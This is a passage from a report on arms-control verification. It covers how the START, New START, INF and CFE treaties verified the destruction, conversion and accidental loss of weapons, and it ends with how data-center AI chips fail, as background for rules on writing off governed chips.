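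START also forbade the owner to attach anything that would lengthen a shortened chassis. The drafters added this ban because the Soviets had completed the elimination procedure on launchers for the SS-23, a missile prohibited by the INF Treaty, and then welded sections back onto some of them. The Soviets may only have wanted longer trucks, but the INF procedure had ended when the inspectors left, and the other side had to worry about what might be welded on afterward. START's ban applied for as long as the truck existed, and it was fairly easy to check because anyone who later saw the truck could measure it.

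The drafters applied the same thinking to submarines. After removing a submarine's launch tubes, the owner could rebuild it for another use. The rebuilt submarine had to look different in satellite images, and any vertical tubes had to be too narrow for the owner's smallest SLBM. A retired missile submarine could therefore carry cruise missiles but not SLBMs.

Satellites could confirm destruction only if the owner left the results in view, so START regulated what had to be visible as well as how items were destroyed. Before eliminating a silo, the owner had to move all missiles, shipping containers and support equipment at least 1,000 meters away, so that analysts would not have to guess what objects near the silo were. If workers removed a submarine's tubes together with the surrounding hull, the vessel had to stay in view for at least ten days after the owner reported the work complete.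 The American drafters wanted this period to ensure that the owner did not keep the missile compartment's ribs or start rebuilding it before the period ended.

The parties used satellites and a short inspection to confirm that a bomber had been destroyed. Cutting up an aircraft took too long for a foreign team to wait, but satellites could follow the work once inspectors had confirmed what kind of bomber it was. Inspectors could come at the start if the bomber was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Such a bomber usually counted as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet, so the owner would have gained by cutting up a less valuable model in its place. For other bombers, inspectors could come only at the end.

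Deadlines mattered most for items that stopped counting before their destruction was finished, such as the bomber, which had a 60-day limit. Submarine launchers also stopped counting early, once workers had removed the hatches and the fairings around them. The owner had 270 days to finish if it cut out the entire missile section, and 180 days if it removed the tubes. START set no deadline for mobile missiles and had little need for one, since each missile counted until workers had finished work on its last piece.

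All these requirements applied to changes that lowered the count. Converting a bomber to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles raised the count, so START required no set procedure or inspection. According to the American analysis, "there is no cheating scenario that makes sense" in that case.

### Cutting, squeezing or smashing a tank

The CFE Treaty let each state choose among several methods every time it destroyed a tank, because the rules had to work for countries with very different workshops. The tank had to arrive complete with its hull, turret and main gun, and the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* prescribed damage to all three.

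| Method | Damage to the gun | Damage to the hull and turret |
|---|---|---|
| Severing | Weld or cut the breech, cut the tube within 100 mm of the breech ring, cut one trunnion | Cut two sections from the rim of the turret opening, cut away the final-drive openings on both sides |
| Deformation | The same cuts or welds | Squeeze hull and turret until each is at least 20 percent narrower |
| Smashing | Visibly bend the breech ring, disable one trunnion, crack or bend the tube | Drop a heavy steel ball until the hull cracks in three places and the turret in one |
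| Explosion | Split the tube, tear off or deform the breech block, rupture the mount | Crack and distort both, and destroy at least one road-wheel station |

The breech is the rear end of the gun, where the crew loads the shell, and the trunnions are the pivots on which the gun tilts. The final drives carry the engine's power to the tracks. A tank treated this way cannot fire, turn its turret, or drive, and replacing any one part would not make it work again.

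The protocol described severing mostly as a series of actions, and an inspector could check each cut with a tape measure. It described smashing and explosion by their results. No one can predict where a steel ball will crack a hull, so workers kept dropping it until there were enough cracks. A standard based on results is easier to apply to an item that is already damaged, since it does not matter which damage came first. A rule for shredding AI chips could likewise set a maximum fragment size.

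Whichever method a state used, the protocol required it to preclude "further use or restoration for military purposes" of the equipment. States could keep the parts that the procedures did not touch. The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved more ways to destroy tanks and armored combat vehicles in May of that year. Most states cut their equipment with torches. Poland preferred an eight-ton ball, which *Cost of TLE Reductions* describes as efficient and economical (TLE stands for treaty-limited equipment). Explosives did poorly in NATO's tests, and squeezing worked well only if workers heated the metal first, which was expensive.

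### How the INF Treaty destroyed 2,692 missiles

The INF Treaty had already shown that two hostile governments could destroy weapons in front of each other on a large scale. By 12 May 1991, almost three years after the treaty entered into force, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The American missiles were 443 ground-launched cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 Pershing IAs. The Soviet missiles were 718 SS-12s, 654 SS-20s, 239 SS-23s and 235 of three other types. These figures come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), which also lists 137 American elimination inspections at Soviet sites and 109 Soviet ones at American sites.

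On average, the Soviet Union destroyed about 13 missiles for each American inspection, and the United States about eight for each Soviet one. The inspectors' workload was greater than this, because they also watched the destruction of launchers, canisters and other equipment. Lajoie put the Soviet total at about 6,000 accountable items. Destroying items in batches made this manageable. The U.S. Air Force drained its cruise missiles of fuel and sawed them in half around the clock, usually over a single weekend. Soviet inspectors flew in, watched for 48 hours and went home until the next batch was ready.

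The U.S. Army bolted its Pershing motors to a stand, fired them until the fuel was gone, crushed the casings and buried what remained on its own land. The Soviet Union blew up most of its SS-20s. Inspectors examined and measured each missile, withdrew to a safe distance for the explosion, and then returned to make sure that nothing was left. The treaty required this second inspection, although Lajoie remarked that the results were unambiguous even from far away.

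Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, if it did so by 1 December 1988, according to *INF Elimination Inspections*. The United States declined because of the cost and complexity. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s, and a Soviet officer told Lajoie that this was a missile's natural death. Launching a missile leaves no parts to weld back together. But it also gave the Soviet rocket forces 72 missile tests, and every missile lifted off on time.

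These numbers show that the procedures worked on the missiles each side had declared, but they provide little evidence about whether either side had others. Lajoie acknowledged that American inspectors could visit only the facilities on the treaty's list and compare what they found there with the declared data. For the rest of the Soviet Union, satellites and other national technical means were far more important. A witnessed elimination is therefore strong evidence about one item, provided the inspectors know which item they are looking at.

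### What destruction cost under the CFE Treaty

*The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that the CFE Treaty's members had reduced their holdings by 47,424 items by the November 1995 deadline, 95 percent of what the treaty required. The total included 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armored combat vehicles and 2,096 combat aircraft. Much of the five percent shortfall was for financial reasons.

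One month after the treaty entered into force in July 1992, Ukraine's deputy defense minister for armaments complained that destroying one T-54 tank cost over 7,000 rubles and one armored personnel carrier over 4,000. Ukraine had 2,450 tanks and 2,222 personnel carriers to destroy, which at those prices would have cost at least 26 million rubles, not counting its 550 surplus aircraft. Inflation was so rapid in 1992 that it is hard to say what this sum was worth. Germany, which had inherited the East German army's equipment, spent an estimated 100 million Deutsche Marks or more on its reductions.

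*Conventional Arms Control* (1993), a study by GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office, estimated that the treaty would cost U.S. agencies more than $134 million in its first three years. Much of this presumably paid for inspections and for hosting other countries' inspectors, since the United States had relatively little to destroy.

The high cost of destruction encouraged states to look for other ways to reduce their totals. Wallner notes that Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies, and that several Central and Eastern European states exported theirs. These transfers were lawful, but the tanks still worked. Belarus stopped destroying equipment in February 1995, saying it would rather sell its tanks than pay to scrap them. Protests from NATO had no effect. Belarus resumed in October, after Germany's foreign minister had promised help and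 the first technical assistance had arrived, but by then it could no longer meet the November deadline.

Russia obtained the largest concession. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had moved many weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. It later promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them by the end of 1995. Russia had destroyed or converted only about a third of them by the deadline and repeatedly objected to the cost of the prescribed methods. At a conference in May 1996, the other members gave it until 2000. They also agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave vehicles in the open with their engine covers raised and let the weather destroy them.

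Decay costs almost nothing, and satellites can monitor it for years. However, it has no clear end point, unlike cutting a gun tube, which an inspector can date to the day. Before a tank has rusted too far, a determined owner could close its covers and start repairs. The members probably accepted the arrangement because the alternative was thousands of intact tanks and no agreed plan for destroying them.

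### New START: fewer cuts and later inspections

The two START treaties dealt with the cost of elimination differently. The Congressional Research Service judged New START's rules far less demanding than the first treaty's. The table lists the main changes.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomber | Tail off, wings off, fuselage cut in two | One cut, through a wing, the tail section or the fuselage |
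| Bomber's remains | On view for 90 days, or until an inspection | On view for 60 days |
| Mobile ICBM | All stages, the front section and the canister destroyed | First-stage motor destroyed, canister separated into two parts |
| Inspectors' role for that missile | Watched the destruction | Could examine the remains for 30 days afterward |
| Missile silo | Satellites only, 90 days on view | Satellites for 60 days, and a right to inspect for 30 |

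A single cut is enough to ground a bomber. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the owner had to remove or destroy one of the "basic elements of flight", again by cutting somewhere other than an assembly joint. But if the owner cut off a wing, the fuselage stayed whole. A well-equipped workshop could have unbolted the stump and fitted a wing from another retired bomber, though this would have been a large job and the 60 days on view would have delayed it. START required a cut through the wing attachment area, which would have made the repair much harder.

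For solid-fuel missiles, New START's elimination rules focused on the first-stage motor, the largest part of the missile. If the owner blew up the motor, it only had to send a notification. If it burned out the propellant, it also had to cut the empty case in half or make a hole in it at least one meter wide. If it washed out the propellant, it had to crush the case, flatten it or cut it in half. It did not have to destroy the upper stages. The owner of a liquid-fuel missile could choose its own method, as long as nobody could use the missile again.

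Inspectors no longer watched the destruction. They could visit within 30 days of the owner's report that the work was complete, and the owner could collect the remains of several missiles or mobile launchers for a single visit. This saved both sides much travel and waiting, but inspectors now had to infer what had been destroyed from what was left. For example, it was easier to confirm that a motor case had a hole in it than that it had held fuel a month before.

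New START cut back on witnessing and thoroughness, but it applied the remaining checks to more kinds of weapon. Inspectors could now visit destroyed silos, which under START were checked only by satellite. The parties also had to destroy solid-fuel missiles from submarines and silos, for which START had set no procedure, in the same way as mobile ones. The owner of a mobile launcher still had to complete the whole set of cuts. If it kept the truck at a declared facility, it also had to paint the truck so that satellites could tell it from a working launcher.

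### The dispute over converted submarines and bombers

New START was most flexible about conversion, which let an owner take a missile launcher or bomber out of the treaty's limits without destroying it, by making it unable to use its missiles or nuclear weapons. The treaty listed some methods, but the owner could also develop its own. It had to describe a new method to the other side no later than five days after starting work. It also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type and make later ones available for inspection for 30 days. If the other side had questions, the two could discuss them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which dealt with the treaty's practical problems. The owner could keep using the new method in the meantime.

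The United States relied heavily on conversion. Under START, it could remove launch tubes from the count only by cutting them and the surrounding hull out of the submarine. New START let it convert some of a submarine's tubes and keep missiles in the rest. The U.S. Navy converted four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, or 56 in all, and the Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons.

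On 5 February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most that the treaty allowed. On the same day, Russia's Foreign Ministry said that it could not confirm the conversions. It argued that the converted tubes and bombers should still count because the United States could reverse the changes. Adding these 97 items would have put the American total at 897. Russia also objected that the United States had left four training silos out of the count. Washington had openly planned to do this, arguing in its 2010 analysis of the treaty that those silos did not meet the definition of a launcher, although START had counted them.

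The United States replied that it had complied fully. It said that its procedures had made the tubes incapable of launching SLBMs and the bombers incapable of using nuclear weapons, and that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible.

The rules gave each side some support. Even the American analysis accepts that an owner had to convert an item in a way the other side could confirm, and Russia said that it could not. But the test was whether a converted item could use its former weapons, and the analysis mentions no duty to rule out later restoration. The CFE Treaty's protocol had included such a duty twenty years earlier. Without one, Russia was in effect asking for evidence of what the United States would do later, which no inspection of a submarine in port can provide. The United States was asking Russia to trust that it would not undo the work in a crisis, when the extra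 launchers would be most useful.

The number 97 makes the practical stakes look larger than they were, because the United States would also have needed missiles and time to return the tubes to service. But the treaty had no arbiter to settle disputes. Russia raised the matter in the commission for years but could not oblige the United States to make further cuts. The question was still unsettled when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

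## Real crashes, wartime losses and missing equipment under these treaties

Crashed bombers caused little trouble under the four treaties. The serious disputes were over tanks and guns that disappeared in wars or passed to forces that no government admitted controlling.

### A stealth bomber crashes under START

On 23 February 2008 an American B-2 bomber, one of only 21 built, crashed on takeoff from Andersen Air Force Base in Guam and burned. Both crew members ejected. *OTD in 2008 The U.S. Air Force Lost Its First B-2 Stealth* (The Aviationist, 2018) gives the bomber's name, Spirit of Kansas, and its number, 89-0127, and shows images of the takeoff and the fire. In early April investigators were still examining the wreckage at Guam, according to *The Unofficial B-2 Downtime Blues* (StrategyPage, 2008). The Air Force had also unofficially grounded the other 20 bombers because it did not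 yet know what had gone wrong. The grounding was good evidence that the accident was real, since few air forces would ground their most expensive aircraft for weeks to support a lie.

START was still in force, so the United States had until 28 February to notify the other parties. Reporting the bomber lost was easier than reporting it disabled, because START's elimination procedure did not fit a B-2, and after such a fire nobody had much reason to object.

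The public cannot learn which report Washington made, because START kept both kinds secret. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) reproduces the secrecy rules that the parties adopted in May 1994. After three months, either side could publish the contents of most notices, including notices that a side had finished eliminating a bomber. The sender could insist on a longer delay for some others, such as notices that missile launchers had dispersed for an exercise. Notices of accidental loss and of disablement beyond repair were among those that had to stay secret.

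The same group of messages included requests for a special session of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where a government would naturally have challenged a reported loss it did not believe. The other governments received all these messages, so the secrecy did not weaken their checks. But because the public could not see the messages, the lack of any published dispute over the B-2 is only weak evidence that no government challenged the loss.

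Published totals don't settle the matter either. In May 2008 the Arms Control Association's *START Anew* cited 1,225 American missiles and bombers from the latest START data, which predated the B-2 crash. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) gives 1,198 for 1 January 2009. The crash explains at most one of the 27 items by which the total fell. The 2009 figures list 19 deployed B-2s, although 20 had survived. The twentieth was probably a test aircraft, which START counted separately.

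Outsiders can easily misread such figures. When the State Department later published detailed New START data, Air & Space Forces Magazine added up 11 deployed B-2s, nine non-deployed ones and two test aircraft, and got 22. That was one more than the manufacturer had built and two more than still existed. Air Force officials explained that the nine already included the two test aircraft, so the true total was 20. This surplus had an innocent explanation, but a bomber that reappeared after being falsely reported lost might look much the same in the published figures.

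Russia had a better source than the published totals. After an American exercise called Global Thunder '09, it used START to request an open display of the B-2s, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *509th responds to start agreement request*. Requests for displays were also on the secret list, but the base reported this one on its website. The treaty allowed such a request within 30 days of a major strategic exercise. A display let Russian satellites count the bombers at their home base, where an extra B-2 would have been hard to explain, but it could not reveal a bomber hidden at another base.

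### Crashes and costly repairs under New START

Russia lost two Tu-95MS bombers in the summer of 2015. One ran off the runway at the Ukrainka air base in the Far East on 8 June and caught fire, and another crashed near Khabarovsk on 14 July, killing two of its crew. On 19 May 2016 an American B-52H crashed on takeoff at Andersen Air Force Base, and all seven people aboard got out. New START required a notice within five days for each of the Russian bombers, and for the B-52H too unless the Air Force had already converted it to conventional use, as it was then doing with part of the fleet.

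Neither government publicly disputed the other's losses. The published totals are again of little use, because a single submarine entering or leaving overhaul could change them by far more than one crash. But each crash happened in peacetime at or near a known place, and news organizations reported it within hours. The unique identifiers also tied each report of loss to a particular aircraft.

In 2019 the U.S. Air Force took a retired B-52H out of desert storage in Arizona to replace the one lost at Guam. A cheating country would also write off one weapon and then field another. The only difference in the American case is that the first bomber really had burned, which is why evidence from the day of the accident matters so much.

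The second B-2 loss began in December 2022, when the landing gear collapsed and the aircraft caught fire. The Air Force later retired it because repair would have been uneconomical, according to Wikipedia's *2008 Andersen Air Force Base B-2 crash*. The American analysis of New START already covered such a case, since it counted a weapon as disabled beyond repair if fixing it cost too much.

The five-day deadline is hard to apply to this case. An air force knows within minutes that a bomber has crashed, but nobody can estimate the cost of repairing a burned stealth aircraft in five days. The decision to retire this bomber became public only in 2024. The deadline is best read as starting when the owner decides against repair, but this lets the owner choose when the weapon leaves the count. Until then the bomber stays on the register as awaiting repair, which does not harm the other side.

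How the parties would have handled this was never tested, because neither side was reporting losses to the other by the time the Air Force made its decision public. Russia had suspended its participation about ten weeks after the fire, and the United States had stopped sending most of its own notices in June 2023.

### Bombers destroyed by an enemy

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones its security service had hidden in trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. They included Tu-95MS bombers, which New START counted, and types it did not count, such as the shorter-range Tu-22M3. Satellite images and video from the drones showed burned bombers, though fewer than 41. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the aircraft were damaged rather than destroyed and that Russia would repair them.

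A drone attack is not an accident in the ordinary sense. This matters less under New START, because a weapon could also leave the count if it was disabled beyond repair, whatever the cause. A bomber that burned down to its wing roots would meet that test. The distinction matters much more under the CFE Treaty, where losses earned credit toward a state's reductions only if they were accidental.

Russia's suspension of the treaty had a larger effect than the definition. Russia had stopped sending data and notices and admitting inspectors, although it promised to stay within the limits. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid, so it held that Russia still owed a notice for each destroyed bomber. No such notice is on public record. The United States had to rely on satellites, which worked well in this case because the bombers had been parked in the open at known bases.

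The two governments' claims show how war changes the incentive to lie. In peacetime, an owner near its limit may gain by exaggerating its losses, because each loss makes room for a replacement. In wartime, it usually plays down its losses to look strong, while its enemy exaggerates them. If New START had been working normally and Russia had insisted that it would repair the bombers, they would have stayed on the count. This would not have put the United States at a disadvantage, because each wreck would have taken up a place that a working bomber could have filled. A verifier can therefore usually accept, at least for the count, an owner's claim that it lost fewer weapons than the images suggest.

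### Tanks lost in Nagorno-Karabakh

The CFE Treaty's hardest cases came from the south Caucasus. Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, when the treaty entered into force in July 1992. Neither state had existed when the negotiators wrote the treaty. In May 1992 the successor states had divided the Soviet arsenal among themselves in the Tashkent Agreement, and each had to declare its share and destroy any excess.

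Some weapons that still existed disappeared from the records during this handover, because Russia had removed them from its count and the receiving country never added them. The departing Russian army left behind several hundred tanks, armored vehicles and guns that were old, stripped or broken, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia reported equipment of this kind as transferred to Armenia. Armenia replied that some of the equipment lacked essential parts, implied that it would neither account for those items nor destroy them, and listed different numbers. The Joint Consultative Group discussed the mismatch but could not resolve it. Azerbaijan also refused to accept equipment in poor condition.

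The rules could have prevented this by keeping each item on the giver's count until the receiver confirmed it. The problem was worse for broken equipment, because the receiving states did not count tanks without engines. Under the treaty, a broken tank still counted until someone had destroyed it properly. Otherwise, a state could leave broken equipment out of its count and repair it later without telling anyone.

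Azerbaijan made the broadest claim, asserting that its losses in the war could not be accounted for or reported. This is harder to deal with than a false figure because there is no number to check. The accident rule did not help, since it covered only accidents and gave credit for few of them. A tank blown apart in battle could not go through ordinary destruction either if its hull, turret and gun were no longer together. An honest state could therefore have lost a hundred tanks in combat and had no approved way to claim them as reductions.

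But Azerbaijan did not offer estimates backed by evidence and ask the other parties for a special arrangement. It let one American team inspect a site in November 1992, and in the first two reduction years it reported no obligation to destroy anything. It had destroyed no weapons when the treaty's limits took effect in November 1995, according to an American report described by the Jamestown Foundation. Boese writes in *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* that Azerbaijan had acknowledged receiving weapons from Russia and Ukraine that implied at least 1,000 reductions. By its own figures, it was 316 items over its limits in December 1997. It said it would not begin to disarm until the conflict was settled.

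Inspectors could not separate real war losses from hidden weapons. Wallner explains that it was hard to estimate what either side had gained or lost in the fighting, and impossible to check on site. Captured tanks made this harder, because each one should have left one state's count and entered another's. Azerbaijan might well have been telling the truth when it said that it did not know its losses, but it could still have had undeclared tanks.

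### Weapons that no state would count

Diplomats called the missing weapons "unaccounted for and uncontrolled" equipment, a term that covers two problems. A weapon is unaccounted for if no state reports it, which a state could fix by correcting its records. It is uncontrolled if it belongs to a force that no party to the treaty admits commanding, such as the army of Nagorno-Karabakh, and fixing that required someone to take responsibility for the force.

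The other parties could estimate the total shortfall because the eight Soviet successor states in the treaty had promised that their reductions would add up to at least what the Soviet Union would have owed. Boese puts the shortfall in 1998 at about 2,100 items. That was equal to about three percent of the more than 72,000 items eliminated under the CFE Treaty over twenty years (Simonet, 2025, *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*). But it was very large for the Caucasus, since the Tashkent Agreement had given Armenia only 1,263 tanks, armored vehicles, guns and helicopters in all. The other parties also could not tell from the total which weapons were missing or who had them. Some had probably rusted away or burned.

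Armenia and Azerbaijan accused each other. According to Caucasus Edition (2013), Azerbaijan claimed that Armenia kept excess weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh, where CFE inspectors could not go. USC Dornsife (2020) reports that Armenia's declared totals mostly met its obligations but left out the weapons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Defense Army. Nobody else declared this allied force's weapons either.

The *Final document of the first conference*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records the positions the parties formally stated in May 1997. The United States and Azerbaijan jointly called on all the parties to resolve the issue as soon as possible. Armenia said it was ready to cooperate, but rejected any link between the missing weapons and a new agreement on the treaty's southern and northern flanks. Georgia called the places with uncontrolled weapons "white spots" and refused to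 negotiate on the Tashkent shares until the parties had dealt with them. Four years later, at the second review conference, the parties noted that the missing equipment harmed the treaty's operation, but did not name any state.

Much better evidence appeared once the weapons were used or captured. After the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Oryx (2020), a website that counts military losses from photographs and video, listed 255 tanks lost on the Armenian side, almost as many as the 258 that the Tashkent Agreement had assigned to Armenia. The real losses were higher, because Oryx leaves out any it cannot see in an image. When Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in September 2023, its Ministry of Defence's *Military equipment, weapons and ammunition seized in the Karabakh region* listed 22 armored vehicles and 47 artillery weapons. Inspectors could have counted these weapons years earlier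 if a party to the treaty had taken responsibility for them and let the inspectors in.

The parties might also have handled combat losses with a method like Oryx's. A state could have claimed credit only for destroyed tanks it could show in photographs, with a place and date for each. This rule would have been unfair to states that lost tanks where nobody had a camera. Such losses were common in 1992 and much less so by 2020.

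### Chechnya, Georgia and Moldova

Russia's wars in Chechnya, a region inside Russia, raised a simpler problem, because Russia controlled its own forces there and could have reported them. The treaty limited how many weapons Russia could keep in its flank area, which included Chechnya. On 8 October 1999 an American spokesman said that Russia was "many, many hundreds" of armored vehicles over this limit, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Alleges Russian CFE Treaty Violations in Chechnya* (1999). Eleven days later Russia gave the Joint Consultative Group its own figures, which put its forces 1,394 armored vehicles, 193 tanks and 305 guns over a newly negotiated limit.

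These figures come from Dunay's *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty*, which follows them over the next two years. By 25 May 2001, three days before the review conference, Russia reported 2,246 armored vehicles in the area, down from 3,534. It was still slightly over the limits for armored vehicles and tanks, but below the limit for guns. A fall like this can mean that units went home or that vehicles were destroyed. Other governments could not check the cause because fighting kept inspectors out of the war zone. The American delegation welcomed the lower figures but said that without more information and access it would "necessarily remain in doubt" about the size of the reductions.

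Still, Russia admitted to having 1,394 vehicles over the limit and openly defended the excess as a security need, so it was probably not inventing losses to get under the limit. The admission is also some evidence that it was not secretly diverting vehicles.

Uncontrolled weapons were a problem again in Georgia and Moldova. According to the U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), two Russian units had moved most of their equipment into Abkhazia and South Ossetia, regions of Georgia that Russia had recognized as independent states. Russia was already within a planned limit for its own flank area, and the move probably lowered its count there further, since the weapons were now outside the area the limit covered. Russia's data under a separate information exchange still showed a considerable amount of equipment in the two regions.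 But Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, and by November 2010 it had refused 90 inspection requests.

By the end of 2001, Russia had removed or destroyed all the weapons it had declared in Moldova. Moldova's ambassador argued in 2009 that the process should also cover weapons that had passed to the separatist authorities in Transnistria, a strip of land along the country's eastern border. Both statements can be true, because the disputed weapons were no longer in Russia's declared stock.

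### No proven case of a false accident

No public record shows that any state was caught inventing an accident under START, New START, the INF Treaty or the CFE Treaty. The nearest thing to a test came in December 2010, when Azerbaijan reported that it had received five Su-25 combat aircraft during 2009 but added only four to its next declaration because one had crashed. The American compliance report repeats this without describing any evidence or objecting. The accident was probably real, since Azerbaijan was openly more than 300 items over its limits at the time and would have gained little by hiding one aircraft.

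States did use other categories to keep weapons out of the count. Russia marked more than 180 armored vehicles as ambulances, and the United States objected. Belarus declared almost 300 tanks as "awaiting export" in 1996, which exempted them from the limits, and then swapped almost 150 of them for tanks in active units. A state with these options had less need to report a false accident, which required inventing a date and a place. The ambulances and export tanks remained where inspectors might see them, which may be why these cases became known.

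The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that no state ever lied about an accident. A successful false report would leave no public trace, and START's secrecy rules would have hidden many unsuccessful ones. If the other side had a ten percent chance of exposing each false report, the probability that five false reports would all have gone unexposed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the CFE Treaty, because the United States published yearly compliance reports that included even small technical problems. Under START and New START, few items crashed, so a state could have told few lies of this kind without attracting attention.

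Secret arms shipments to Armenia show how much treaty inspections could miss. Between 1994 and 1996, Russia sent Armenia 84 tanks, 50 armored vehicles and 116 guns. Neither country reported the transfers, although both belonged to a treaty whose inspectors were making hundreds of visits a year. A Russian investigation revealed the shipments in 1997, and without it the other parties might have had only rumors. A false report that three tanks had burned in a depot would surely have been harder to detect.

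### What made a loss believable

The cases differ most in how much evidence came from someone other than the owner.

| Reported loss | What others could examine | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American B-2, 2008 | Wreck at a known base, film, press reports, later satellite counts | 1 of 21 | No public dispute |
| Russian Tu-95MS bombers, 2015 | Known crash places, press reports, identifiers | 2 | No public dispute |
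| Russian bombers hit by drones, 2025 | Satellite images, the attacker's video | Disputed | No notice on public record |
| Azerbaijani Su-25, reported in 2010 | Nothing that the American report mentions | 1 | Left out of the count without recorded objection |
| Azerbaijan's war losses, early 1990s | Almost nothing, since inspectors could not enter | Never given | Never resolved |

Wreckage is the best evidence of a loss, because a state usually can't produce a wreck without giving up a weapon. Satellite images were most useful for bombers, which stand on open airfields, but the images could not show whether a tank inside a shed had an engine.

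Witnesses help most when they have no reason to support the owner. Local journalists' film of a crash is more convincing than an air force's report alone, and an enemy's admission that its attack destroyed nothing would be better evidence than a claim of 41 hits. In Nagorno-Karabakh nearly every witness belonged to one of the armies, and each army had a reason to lie about tanks.

Governments were more willing to accept a loss without proof when few items were involved, as with the Su-25. This is reasonable for a single report, since one aircraft rarely changes a military balance, but a government could cheat by reporting one loss at a time. Other governments can guard against this by comparing the reports with how often such items normally fail. The United States lost two of its 21 B-2s to accidents between 2008 and 2022. If it had reported two losses every year, Russia would have had good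 reason to doubt the next report, even with video of the fire.

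## How AI chips fail and what happens to the broken ones

The bomber crashes in the previous section were years apart and each one made the news, but AI chips fail every day in any large data center. When Meta trained AI models on about 100,000 chips at once, something failed about every 18 minutes (Salpekar, Varma et al., *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

Most of these failures probably did not destroy a chip. Some were interruptions, in which the work stops but the chip may be sound. In others, technicians swapped the chip in a server for another, though the one they removed may work again after a repair. A chip is permanently dead only if it cannot work again in any machine. Only permanent death resembles the treaties' disablement beyond repair, but operators publish much more about interruptions, which cost them money every day.

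### The parts of a chip

Most governed AI chips would be graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI. Its main data-center models include, from oldest to newest, the V100, A100, H100 and B200. People use "chip" for any of several parts that fit inside one another, and a fault in one part may leave the others working.

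| Part | What it does | If only this part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | A piece of silicon a few centimeters across that does the calculations (the B200 has two) | The chip is dead, or gives wrong answers in some calculations |
| Stacked memory | Thin memory dies piled up beside the processor, which hold the data it is working on | The processor still works, but replacing a stack is very hard |
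| Package | The base that joins the processor and memory with very fine wiring | Both may be sound, but reconnecting them is very hard |
| Board | Supplies power and connects the package to the server | A workshop can repair the board or move the package to another one |
| Server | Holds the GPUs, usually eight, with ordinary processors, cables and fans | The GPUs work in another server |

A rule for write-offs should count GPUs, not servers. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server at Google has more than 100 replaceable parts and that the whole machine stops when one of them fails. An owner could therefore truthfully report an H100 server as broken while all eight of its GPUs still worked.

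### Faults that a restart or a repair can cure

Nvidia's software reports many GPU faults as numbered codes, and each code points to a remedy. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) sorts the codes that appeared in a cluster of 504 B200s in South Korea. Some memory errors required only restarting the program, while errors in the direct links between GPUs required resetting the GPU. If a server could no longer detect one of its GPUs, the remedy was to reboot the server. Even a GPU that has disappeared from its server may therefore come back. One server in the cluster lost contact with a GPU on 20 October 2025 and again on 9 November, and had a different GPU fault on 29 November, so it had evidently been back in service between faults.

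*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different estimates of how many failures a restart can fix. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures. A study of 256 GPUs estimated that a restart could fix 73 percent. Part of the gap may arise because operators with spare servers may replace a suspect one without checking whether a restart would fix it. Replacing a server is therefore only weak evidence that the chip was faulty.

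GPU memory has spare rows, and when a row fails, the GPU uses a spare in its place, as Cui, Ranjan and colleagues explain in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). The spares eventually run out. According to Lablup, an owner has to replace a GPU once eight rows in a single section of its memory have failed with errors the hardware could not correct.

The processor in such a GPU may still work perfectly, and so may most of the memory. The owner has a legitimate reason to remove it, because one more memory error could halt a job on thousands of other GPUs. But someone who runs smaller jobs and doesn't mind an occasional crash could keep using it, so this may be the hardest kind of broken chip for an accounting rule to handle.

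A chip can also fail without producing an error code. Another GPU in Lablup's cluster used up 254 spare rows in 55 days on errors that the hardware corrected, and no code appeared. The server then stopped recognizing the GPU, and the operators replaced it on 17 November. An honest owner could not have provided an error code for this failure, but could have supported its report with the count of spare rows.

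Other damage is permanent. If a power fault burns the processor die or a technician cracks it, the circuits are too small to repair. The package may look almost the same from the outside as a working one.

### Chips that fail only at some work

Some defective chips work normally most of the time. Training a large AI model drives a chip close to its limits, which can expose hidden defects in marginal chips that would probably have passed factory tests, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Different programs also use different circuits, so if a defect affects only one kind of arithmetic, programs that never use that kind will run correctly.

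The worst of these defects cause silent data corruption, in which the chip gives a wrong answer without any error message. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-center GPU. They ran 63 small test programs, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Only about one percent of the silent errors produced an infinite or undefined value, which software can easily detect, while the rest produced values that looked like ordinary numbers.

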